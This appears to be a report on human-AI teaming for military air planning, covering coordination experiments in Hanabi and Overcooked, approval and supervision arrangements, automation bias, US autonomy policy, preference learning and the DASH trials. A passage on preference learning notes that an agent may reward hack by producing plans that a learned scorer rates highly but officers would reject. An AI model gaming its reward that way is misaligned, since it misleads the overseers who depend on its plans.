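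*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In both, the agent wrongly assumes the other player will play perfectly, but this lowers its score only in the cooperative game, where it needs the other player's help. In the competitive game, the agent picks an option that earns it 3 points against a perfect reply, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks an option that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

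### Conventions that only one pair shares

Partners can also fail when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a scout aircraft must signal a strike aircraft to attack or hold, and can do so only by turning left or right. One pair of agents trains together and settles on left for "attack", while another pair trains separately and settles on right. Each pair succeeds every time with its own partner, but if a tester swaps the partners, the strike aircraft attacks when it should hold and holds when it should attack.

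| | Striker from the first pair | Striker from the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Scout from the first pair | 100% | 0% |
| Scout from the second pair | 0% | 100% |

Neither convention is better, and testing either pair on its own would not reveal the problem. With an unfamiliar scout, a striker that ignored the signal and tossed a coin would do better than a fully trained one, because it would be right half the time.

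Real agents have failed almost as badly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier results for an agent called SAD, which averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents it hadn't trained with. Carroll and colleagues note that some Hanabi agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which a person would have no reason to guess.

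A training method called Other-Play is meant to prevent such private codes. It shuffles interchangeable labels, such as left and right or the colours of the cards. In the scout example, a code based on turning would then work only half the time. If the scout also had a cruder signal that worked 80 per cent of the time with any partner, the agent would learn to use that one. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents averaged 24.1 points with copies of themselves, 22.5 with agents they hadn't trained with, and 15.8 with people in a small trial.

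### The Hanabi experiment

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one pile for each colour, in order, and score a point for each card they add. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards but can see only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. A discard earns a token back, and three wrong plays end the game. Hints are so scarce that players have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment.

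Siu and colleagues, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MIT and the US Air Force's AI accelerator, compared two partners. One was an Other-Play agent, chosen because its method had the best record with unfamiliar partners. The other was SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, including conventions common among human players.

Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one partner and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order across the group. They didn't tell participants which partner was which, so a general prejudice against learned agents can't explain the answers. After each game, participants rated 12 statements, including one about whether they trusted the agent. At the end, they compared the two partners on eight questions.

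The choice of partner made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including those about trust, reliability and which agent played better. The exception was mental workload, because some people found the Other-Play agent less work once they had given up trying to cooperate with it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that one participant got a headache from the agent's bad play, and that another considered SmartBot dumb but workable.

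The 10 people who rated themselves less experienced gave the two partners similar ratings, while the 19 experts rated the Other-Play agent much lower than SmartBot. Experience was associated with higher scores only in the SmartBot games, but the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to prove that experts' knowledge was less useful with the Other-Play agent.

The experiment had only 29 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in score and doesn't show that the partners were equally good. It also doesn't show whether people disliked learned agents or unfamiliar conventions, because SmartBot started with human habits, while Other-Play is designed for partners that trained in the same way. Three games gave people little time to learn the agent's habits, and human players usually agree on conventions beforehand.

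### What predicts whether people like a partner

A larger experiment helps to separate these explanations. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents, five of which were trained with machine learning. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each didn't count. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average game score. They then rated each agent's teamwork on a scale from 0 to 35.

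The researchers also had the agents play one another and measured features of their play to see whether any predicted the human ratings. In the table, 0 means no relation to the rating, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The last column leaves out RandomBot, which makes random moves, because it got the lowest ratings and one agent that extreme can create a correlation by itself.

| Measure | Correlation, all agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
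|---|---|---|
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| How strongly one player's move is linked to the other's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The team's score explains about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings with RandomBot included and 4 per cent without it. The best predictor, the link between the players' moves, explains 27 per cent with RandomBot and 11 per cent without it. None of the measures, including score, is a good guide to preference. Siu and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a general-purpose reward for training good partners. People seemed to like variety in Hanabi, for example, but might want a very repetitive partner in a factory.

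Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent already had enough information to identify the card as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also calculate that when discards of playable cards rise by one percentage point, the rating falls by 9 points. This extrapolates beyond their data, because no agent except RandomBot made this mistake more than about 0.5 per cent of the time when playing with other agents. Within that range, the predicted fall is at most about 4.5 points.

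Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. An agent trained this way first learns to act only on what the cards and hints literally show. Each later version learns to play with a partner that behaves like the previous version. People rated these agents above the rule-based ones, so people will accept a learned partner if its moves make sense to them.

SmartBot and the Other-Play agent got similar teamwork ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say this largely agrees with the 2021 result, although participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The earlier group may have included a larger share of experts, who disliked the Other-Play agent most.

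### How far a card game resembles a command staff

Hanabi tests whether partners can work out each other's intentions from their actions, and it forbids almost every other form of communication. In an air operations centre, a planner who doesn't understand why a colleague moved a tanker can ask, so one puzzling move would probably do less damage there than in Hanabi. Siu and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to games with looser limits on communication.

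The resemblance is closer when time is short or the agent can't explain itself. If an agent reassigns tankers after a breakdown, planners may have only minutes to adjust everything that depends on those tankers, and they'll have to guess what the agent will do next. Planners also share conventions from doctrine and years of exercises, which an agent trained by self-play would have no way to learn.

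The experts' reaction is especially concerning because experienced officers would be the main users. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar types of situation, and that an unpredictable partner makes this harder. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the example of a missile-defence assistant for crew members with 25 years' experience.

Preference is not the same as performance, so a headquarters might reasonably keep an unpopular tool that produces better plans. Distrust is useful when an agent is wrong, but the danger is that staff will stop cooperating with a tool that could have helped them, as some of the Hanabi players did. A human partner makes a good baseline for judging this, since people can be frustrating too. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes such a baseline, with 94 people playing Hanabi with another person as well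 as with a rule-based and a learned agent.

### Training agents for human partners

An agent can practise with a partner that acts more like a person than a copy of itself would. Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The cooks can block each other's way, and in one kitchen neither can make a soup alone.

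The team recorded people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. It trained one neural network to imitate the players in half of the recordings and a second to imitate those in the other half. It then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, starting with self-play and increasingly pairing it with the first network. The team tested the agent with the second network, so the agent couldn't succeed just by learning its training partner's quirks.

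Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the test imitation. The agent that had practised with an imitation did much better with that test imitation. It also outscored the self-play agents with real people in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin, which was significant in only some of them. The imitation predicted real people's behaviour poorly, so even a crude model of a partner seems better than assuming that the partner plays like the agent. Planning software that relied entirely on the model was affected more by its errors, and often got stuck when the model was wrong.

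Developers can also train an agent with many different partners, but the partners have to differ in their preferences as well as their methods. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that failed with a person who wanted to make tomato soup. Its training partners had made onion soup in different ways, but none had preferred tomatoes, so the agent ignored the person's choice and produced worthless soups of mixed onions and tomatoes. A scheduling agent could fail similarly if all its simulated planners wanted to hit as many targets as possible and its real commander wanted to keep tankers in reserve.

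*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a trial of CoMeDi, an agent that had trained with partners using deliberately different conventions. Twenty-five people played with it and three other agents in one *Overcooked* kitchen. CoMeDi was the only agent with which they scored significantly higher than people did with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). This evidence is encouraging but weak, because if all four agents were only as good as the expert, at least one would still produce a result this strong about one time in six.

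Other projects try to help partners adapt to each other during play. The agent in *CooT* (2025) adjusts to its partner. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) instead helps the person by adding arrows to the screen that show where the agent will probably go next. A scheduling agent could similarly display the tanker assignments it expects to make before it commits to them.

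### Personnel recovery: an expert's judgement and a program's search

A team can also avoid much of this guesswork by giving people and software separate jobs. In Walsh and colleagues' personnel-recovery model, an expert estimates cause and effect, and software searches for strategies.

Blue wants to rescue its downed aircrew from Red territory and, less urgently, to secure or destroy their aircraft's sensitive equipment. The two sides act over two rounds. For example, Blue can mobilise recovery teams in the first and resupply the crew in the second.

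Each side has six possible actions and can use or omit each one, which gives 2⁶ = 64 strategies. The software discards those that exceed a side's resources, leaving 27 for Red and 30 for Blue, or 810 pairings. The software can evaluate all of them, whereas human planners have time to consider only a few courses of action.

The expert also has a lot to do, because even this small model needs 134 numbers to describe causes and effects. Walsh and colleagues used a simplified formula to fill in those numbers and set the resource limits arbitrarily, so the strategies in this notional example are not advice about a real rescue.

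One variation shows why an expert should check the results too. When Red did nothing and Blue had unlimited resources, the software recommended three strategies for Blue. All three ended with securing the equipment, and none included resupplying the crew or dealing with threats to them, although rescuing the crew counted four times as much. This was probably because the model treated the absence of Red jamming as a strong cause of a successful rescue. Once Walsh and colleagues removed the effects of Red's inaction, the software recommended mobilising recovery teams and then resupplying the crew. A recovery officer might well question the first recommendations, but the software could not detect the problem itself.

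Walsh and colleagues score the combined system at 192 for suitability and human planners alone at 138. Assuredness, or how easily an expert can verify the system, accounts for 30 of the 54 points of difference, but they don't mention it when they explain the gap. They do mention robustness, on which both have the same rating. The study didn't include a trial of planners working with and without the system, so the case for the system rests on the reasoning behind its design.

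### Whether a team beats its better member

Supporters of human-AI teams often assume that people and AI together will outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this assumption using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means the team did better.

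| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content such as text | +0.19 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The gain for creating content is so uncertain that there may have been none.

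Two tasks from one set of experiments show how the benefit of combining people with AI can depend on which is better at the task alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision, and some of the losses may come from people relying too much on the AI's advice or ignoring it when it was right.

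Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right.

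Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with worse teamwork when people got no such feedback (−0.31) and with better teamwork when they did (+0.30). The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero. Berger and colleagues point out that studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback can show whether it causes the improvement.

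Classifying a photograph is very different from planning an air campaign, and the AI systems in these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier. AI has improved greatly since then, so it is probably now the stronger member of the team in more tasks, and teams lost most when the AI was stronger. A headquarters therefore needs to find out whether its officers or the AI do each part of a job better before deciding which should have the final say on it. For example, the solver in the master air attack plan coordinated tankers well, and officers who rearranged its schedule by instinct could lose some of that benefit. They may still have good reasons to change which missions it schedules, because the mission values leave out some of what they know about the commander's priorities.

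Only three of the 106 experiments tested a division of work like this, with people and AI assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.87.

Feedback would also be harder to provide in an air operations centre, where results come slowly and don't show what a rejected plan would have achieved. Simulator exercises could give staff much quicker feedback and let them try both plans, but if the simulator modelled the enemy inaccurately, staff would learn to trust the agent in the wrong situations.

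## Organising human approval and feedback

An officer with the final say over an AI tool's proposals may still have little influence on what happens, for instance if the proposals arrive faster than anyone can read them. A headquarters therefore has to decide what its staff will be asked to approve, how much time they will get, and what the tool will learn from their answers.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

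People can approve each action before it happens (often called human "in the loop"), supervise the system and stop it if something goes wrong (human "on the loop"), or set limits beforehand and let the system act freely within them.

| Person's role | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | What the action will do, what it rules out, and the main alternatives | From the proposal until it is too late to act |
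| Supervises and can stop the system | What normal behaviour looks like, early signs of failure, and what follows a stop | From the first visible sign of trouble until the harm is permanent |
| Sets limits beforehand | How the system behaves near its limits, and what conditions the limits assume | Hours or days beforehand, but none once the system is running |

Suppose an agent reassigns tankers when one breaks down. If it proposes a change every two minutes and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the headquarters needs three officers to keep up. A supervisor who lets changes go ahead without checking each one still has to catch the bad ones in time. If a mistake shows on the display four minutes after the order, and the tanker can turn back without harm until ten minutes after the order, the supervisor has six minutes to notice the mistake, decide and act. The agent may stay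 confident when it makes a mistake, as KataGo did.

Setting limits removes the time pressure, but the commander has to make the judgement earlier, with less information. A commander might allow any reassignment that leaves every mission enough fuel and keeps one tanker in reserve. If jamming delays fuel reports, the agent can obey that rule while aircraft run short. This arrangement therefore requires confidence in the agent. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said of future AI targeting that people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

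A headquarters can use different arrangements for different decisions. Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, proposes in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024) that people should decide whether to use lethal force and set the rules for using it. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. People and machines would choose tactics together. Hinote presents these proposals as hypotheses and expects some of them to be wrong.

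A veto is a weaker control than required approval because the action goes ahead if nobody responds, whereas an action that needs approval does not. The two arrangements may work almost identically on a quiet day but very differently when staff are overloaded, which is also when mistakes are most likely.

Hinote also wants people to be "inside the loop", able to correct an algorithm while it keeps working. For example, staff might notice that the program is using up scarce weapons too quickly because it has misjudged how likely those weapons are to succeed. They would need to understand the commander's intent well enough to recognise the problem, and have tools to fix it without stopping operations.

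### Who controls the filter

In one of the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software produced about 6,000 options for 20 problems, or 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. Ten seconds is enough to read a short summary but not to check whether a plan would work.

An officer who has three minutes per problem and spends a minute on each option can review only three. If there are 300 options, software has to discard the other 297 first, so the rule that ranks them matters more than the officer's final approval.

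In the earlier reward example, plan C is a compromise between destroying targets and saving aircraft. It doesn't get the highest score at any value of w, the penalty for each aircraft lost. A filter that shows only the highest-scoring plan will therefore always hide plan C, and one that shows the top two will still hide it when w is between 1 and 2. A commander who would have preferred plan C won't know that it was available.

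Approving every plan therefore partly means setting limits beforehand, and the commander should control them. The commander could approve the ranking rule, including the value of w, before the shift starts, and the software could record who changes the rule.

The options on the screen should also differ in ways that matter, since three plans that vary only in take-off time give the officer no real choice. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, suggest that in uncertain situations a range of near-optimal solutions may help more than a single "optimal" one. Staff can check the filter by reading a random sample of the options it discarded. If one in ten of those deserved an officer's attention, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that did.

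### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Even with only three options to read, an officer may approve the top one out of habit. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make staff more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying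 an aircraft has a right answer, while planning an air campaign may not.

The best-known military cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

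Automation bias was only part of the cause. The Tornado's electronic identification was probably not working, so the crew lacked the evidence that would most easily have shown the computer was wrong. More scepticism would have helped only if the crew had also had another way to identify the aircraft, or permission to wait.

The opposite failure is to reject good advice, as some expert Hanabi players did when they stopped cooperating with a partner they found baffling. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. A careful officer rejects 6 of the bad ones but also 9 of the good ones.

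| Officer | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if accepting bad advice costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Checks carefully | 4 | 9 | 13 | 29 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When both errors are equally harmful, the careful officer does worse than one who accepts everything. When accepting bad advice does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, checking is clearly worthwhile. A tanker schedule may be closer to the first case and a target list to the second. The share of recommendations that officers accept is hard to interpret by itself, because a high share could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it.

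Human checking also works better for some tasks than for others. Hinote points out that an experienced refuelling planner can quickly see whether software has matched aircraft to tankers sensibly. People can't easily picture a contest between radios, radars and jammers, so they may not understand a program's recommendation in time. Requiring approval for these recommendations delays the decision and adds little judgement.

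### The cost of slow approval

Approval delays can themselves cause harm. If aircraft waiting for a tanker have 20 minutes of spare fuel, one eight-minute approval is safe, but three in a row take 24 minutes, longer than the spare fuel lasts. Hinote argues that a unit that reverts to human-only command mid-battle will slow down and put itself in a worse position.

The Pentagon has applied similar reasoning to counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The memo doesn't cover plans written by AI, but a headquarters could similarly hold staff as accountable for refusing those plans as for approving them.

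Speed is a weaker reason to skip human approval when an action is hard to undo. A headquarters could let an agent move a tanker between two orbits without asking if no mission loses fuel, but require approval to cancel a mission. It could also replace a series of approvals with one from an officer who has authority over the whole change. Both steps save time and leave the most important decisions to people.

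### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that Pentagon policy at the time didn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 text doesn't either.

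The directive's categories depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

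Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles, don't need this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

Approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks under the original approval.

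The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so planning aids mostly fall outside it. The US Air Force complicates this by calling an air operations centre a weapon system, but the directive's categories concern selecting and engaging targets, and a program that schedules tankers does neither. A program that chooses targets and sends them straight to weapons would be much harder to exclude. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also mentions pointing out possible targets to an operator and prioritising selected ones, so the directive can cover those functions when they are part of a weapon. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

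Some more general policies do apply to planning tools. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch it off if it misbehaves. A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but they are not binding.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the 10 were at an early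 stage, so it's unclear from the survey how common these gaps are.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by early September, so a new edition may have replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum also requires national security AI in general, not just weapons, to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. It also holds commanders accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, privacy and free speech, not the quality of an AI tool's plans.

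The Pentagon's targeting doctrine seems to be moving from human approval towards supervision. According to a Russian summary on Mail.ru of Bloomberg's reporting, an April 2026 revision describes systems in which AI can start an action while a person monitors it, whereas previously a person started the action. The revision also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

### Learning from demonstrations and interventions

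Approval deals with one plan at a time, but a person's response can also change how an agent behaves in future. The simplest way to teach an agent is by demonstration. An expert performs the task while software records each situation and the action taken, and the agent then learns to imitate the expert.

Small errors add up when an agent copies an expert's recorded actions. If it copies the expert correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. After a mistake, it may face a situation that the expert never encountered, so the recording does not show how to recover.

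Waytowich, Hare and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory tried to get more training from a single recorded human demonstration by using it to design a series of practice battles (*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, 2022). The recording determined where units started and how hard each battle was. An agent that starts close to victory needs only a few good orders to earn a reward, so it learns quickly and can move on to harder starting positions. It still learns by trial and error, so it can discover actions the expert didn't show.

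The agent matched the human expert and beat other deep reinforcement learning agents in a StarCraft II battle based on a military scenario. This is good evidence that one demonstration can reduce blind searching. But the agent still needed a simulator to practise in and a reward to pursue, so developers still have to get both right.

In an intervention, a person watches the agent and corrects it when it goes wrong. The corrections cover situations the agent gets into, which an expert's demonstration may never include. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes an Army planning system that would work largely this way. Staff could tell it to approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen, or forbid it to go too close to a mountain. They could also change how much weight it gives different goals. In the paper's fictional account of its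 use, a staff sergeant sketches on a board, moves units in a virtual sandbox, or marks part of a plan and says "fix that".

The proposal describes a system the Army Research Laboratory hopes to build, so it can't show that the system would learn correctly from feedback. "Fix that" indicates that something is wrong but not what. If a planner moves a tanker away from an orbit, the reason might be the weather, a nearby missile site or a request from an ally. An agent that infers the wrong reason could avoid that orbit long after the weather has cleared. Choosing a reason from a short menu would take the planner a few seconds and make the correction much more informative.

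If nobody corrects a plan, the staff may have approved of it or may have been too busy to look. An agent that treats every uncorrected plan as a good one will learn from the staff's automation bias and produce more plans like the ones they failed to check. The software should therefore record whether anyone opened a plan and for how long, and leave unread plans out of the training data.

### Learning from preferences

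Experts often find it easier to compare two plans than to demonstrate a good one or give it a score. A standard formula turns these pairwise preferences into numbers. It gives each plan a score, s, and assumes that:

chance that an officer prefers plan C to plan B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s of C − s of B)))

If two options have equal scores, an officer has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. If one option's score is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73 per cent. The software finds the scores that best match the officers' choices.

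Suppose ten officers compare the three plans from the filter example. Eight of them prefer plan C to plan B, and six prefer plan B to plan A. The first result implies that plan C's score is 1.39 higher than plan B's, and the second implies that plan B's is 0.41 higher than plan A's. If plan A's score is 0, then plan B's is 0.41 and plan C's is about 1.79. The formula predicts that 86 per cent of officers would prefer plan C to plan A, although nobody has compared those two plans directly.

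The officers' choices have put the compromise plan first, which no value of w could do. The main attraction of learning from preferences is that the officers don't have to agree on how many targets an aircraft is worth, or even know that they are making that trade-off.

Comparing every pair isn't practical for long lists. The 300 options for one problem make 44,850 pairs, which at a minute each would take a month of nonstop reading. Developers instead collect fewer comparisons and train a neural network to predict scores for the remaining plans. An agent can then use those predictions as its reward. It may reward hack by finding plans that the network rates highly but officers would reject, so the officers need to keep comparing new plans as the agent changes.

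### What expert feedback can't show

A single score per plan can hide serious disagreement. If five officers always prefer plan A and the other five always prefer plan B, the formula gives the plans equal scores, as it would if all ten had tossed a coin. The agent would treat the plans as interchangeable, although whichever it chose, half the officers would consider the choice a mistake. The software could keep separate scores for each officer or group, but a commander would still have to decide whose preferences the agent should follow.

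Experts also have to judge most plans by how plausible they look, even though plausible plans can fail and good plans can look strange. Hinote expects algorithms trained to direct military operations to find novel strategies, as AlphaGo did in Go, but also to produce some junk. Officers who mark down every unfamiliar plan will reject the novel strategies along with the junk. An agent trained on their preferences may then produce familiar plans faster, which is useful but well short of what the game results led people to hope for.

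Results would settle some of these arguments, but most plans are never carried out. If software offers 300 options and the commander chooses one, the other 299 have no real outcome. The plans that are carried out are the ones officers liked, so the records can't show whether the officers were right to reject the others.

A single result is weak evidence of how good a plan is. If one plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, it would take roughly 350 trials of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A campaign provides one trial, in conditions that won't recur. Hung and colleagues add that it is often unclear which event or action led to a result in a wargame, so it is hard to decide what to reward.

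A simulator can run the rejected plans hundreds of times, but its results depend on how well it models the enemy. The reviewing officers may know no more about the enemy than the people who built the simulator.

### Whether feedback can fix poor transfer

Supporters of human feedback think it can make an agent useful outside the simulator it trained in. People know things that the simulator leaves out, such as an ally's objection to flights over its territory, and can pass them on in a sentence. Interventions during exercises also provide data from conditions closer to those the agent will meet. McDowell and colleagues argue that people and AI working together have outperformed either alone in a range of fields. On average, though, the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' review did not, so a headquarters can't assume it will benefit.

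The case against relying on human feedback is that people can correct only the mistakes they recognise. A planner will notice a tanker in the wrong place but may not notice that an agent has misjudged how an enemy will respond to a new tactic. Corrections may also fix one weakness and leave others, as happened when KataGo learned to resist one version of the ring attack and then lost to another. The developers of Swift, the racing drone, could correct their simulator with measurements from real flight, but an officer's opinion of a plan doesn't measure its effects.

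Feedback is therefore better at fixing a badly stated goal than a bad model of the enemy. If an agent wastes aircraft because its reward undervalues them, officers can see the problem and their preferences can correct the reward. If the simulated enemy is too passive, officers may notice that the agent's plans are reckless, but they can't supply the data needed to predict what a real enemy would do.

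A team can test whether feedback improves an agent's plans for scenarios that officers have not commented on by setting some scenarios aside before collecting any feedback. The agent plans for these scenarios before and after training on the feedback, and a different group of officers judges the plans without knowing which are which. If the later plans are better, the agent has probably learned something about what officers want, rather than just a set of corrections to particular scenarios. The team can then run both sets of plans against an opposing team that is free to choose its own tactics, to see whether the plans that officers prefer also do better in a fight.

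## Running a trial and reading its results

To find out whether an AI tool improves its decisions, a headquarters has to test the tool on the kind of work it does. The US Air Force has run such trials since April 2025, in a series called DASH, and has published some striking figures. The meaning of such figures depends on what the trial measured and whether the comparison was fair.

### Performance, effectiveness and suitability

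Walsh and colleagues sort measures into three kinds. Measures of performance describe the software's own output, such as how long it takes to produce a plan. Measures of effectiveness describe what the output achieves, such as the share of targets destroyed. Measures of suitability describe whether a headquarters can run the tool, secure it, understand it and connect it to its other software.

The RAND team drew up a scorecard for AI that helps write the master air attack plan. This table lists some of its measures.

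| Kind of measure | Matching aircraft to targets | Improving the whole fleet's results | Working within the existing headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Time to produce a plan, share of invalid assignments | Better outcomes in simulation | Usable at different levels of command |
| Effectiveness | Share of targets destroyed | Enemy losses compared with friendly losses | Time for the whole planning process, room left for urgent targets |
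| Suitability | Time the system is up and running | Decision-makers' trust in its assessments | Links to other software, security, trained people to fix errors |

A tool can improve one kind of measure and worsen another. Suppose software cuts the time needed to assign aircraft from four hours to one minute, but the centre's other programs can't read the result, so staff spend five hours typing it in. The planning process now takes about an hour longer than before.

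The RAND team's own comparison of a solver with a greedy rule covered only a few of these measures, mainly time, distance from the best plan and tanker use. No headquarters staff worked with either method, so the comparison couldn't cover trust or links to other software.

The scorecard has no pass marks, so a team has to set them before the trial. Afterwards, it will be tempted to choose marks that its tool has already reached. The team also has to define its terms precisely enough for two people to score the same plan the same way. When two RAND researchers separately sorted the DARPA metrics into categories, they disagreed widely at first, and a word like "viable" leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

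Walsh and colleagues quote the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which required tests "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions". They think this requirement clearly applies to AI in many cases.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

DASH is short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each event lasts two weeks and takes place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Developers work alongside battle managers and write small programs that each help with one step of the job. The battle managers then try the programs in simulated combat.

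The first event had four company teams, a military coding team, and battle managers from the United States and Canada. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, by the Air Force public affairs writer Henley (2025), explains that the task was to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable when something appeared on the battlefield. The right action might be to attack it, rescue it or resupply it.

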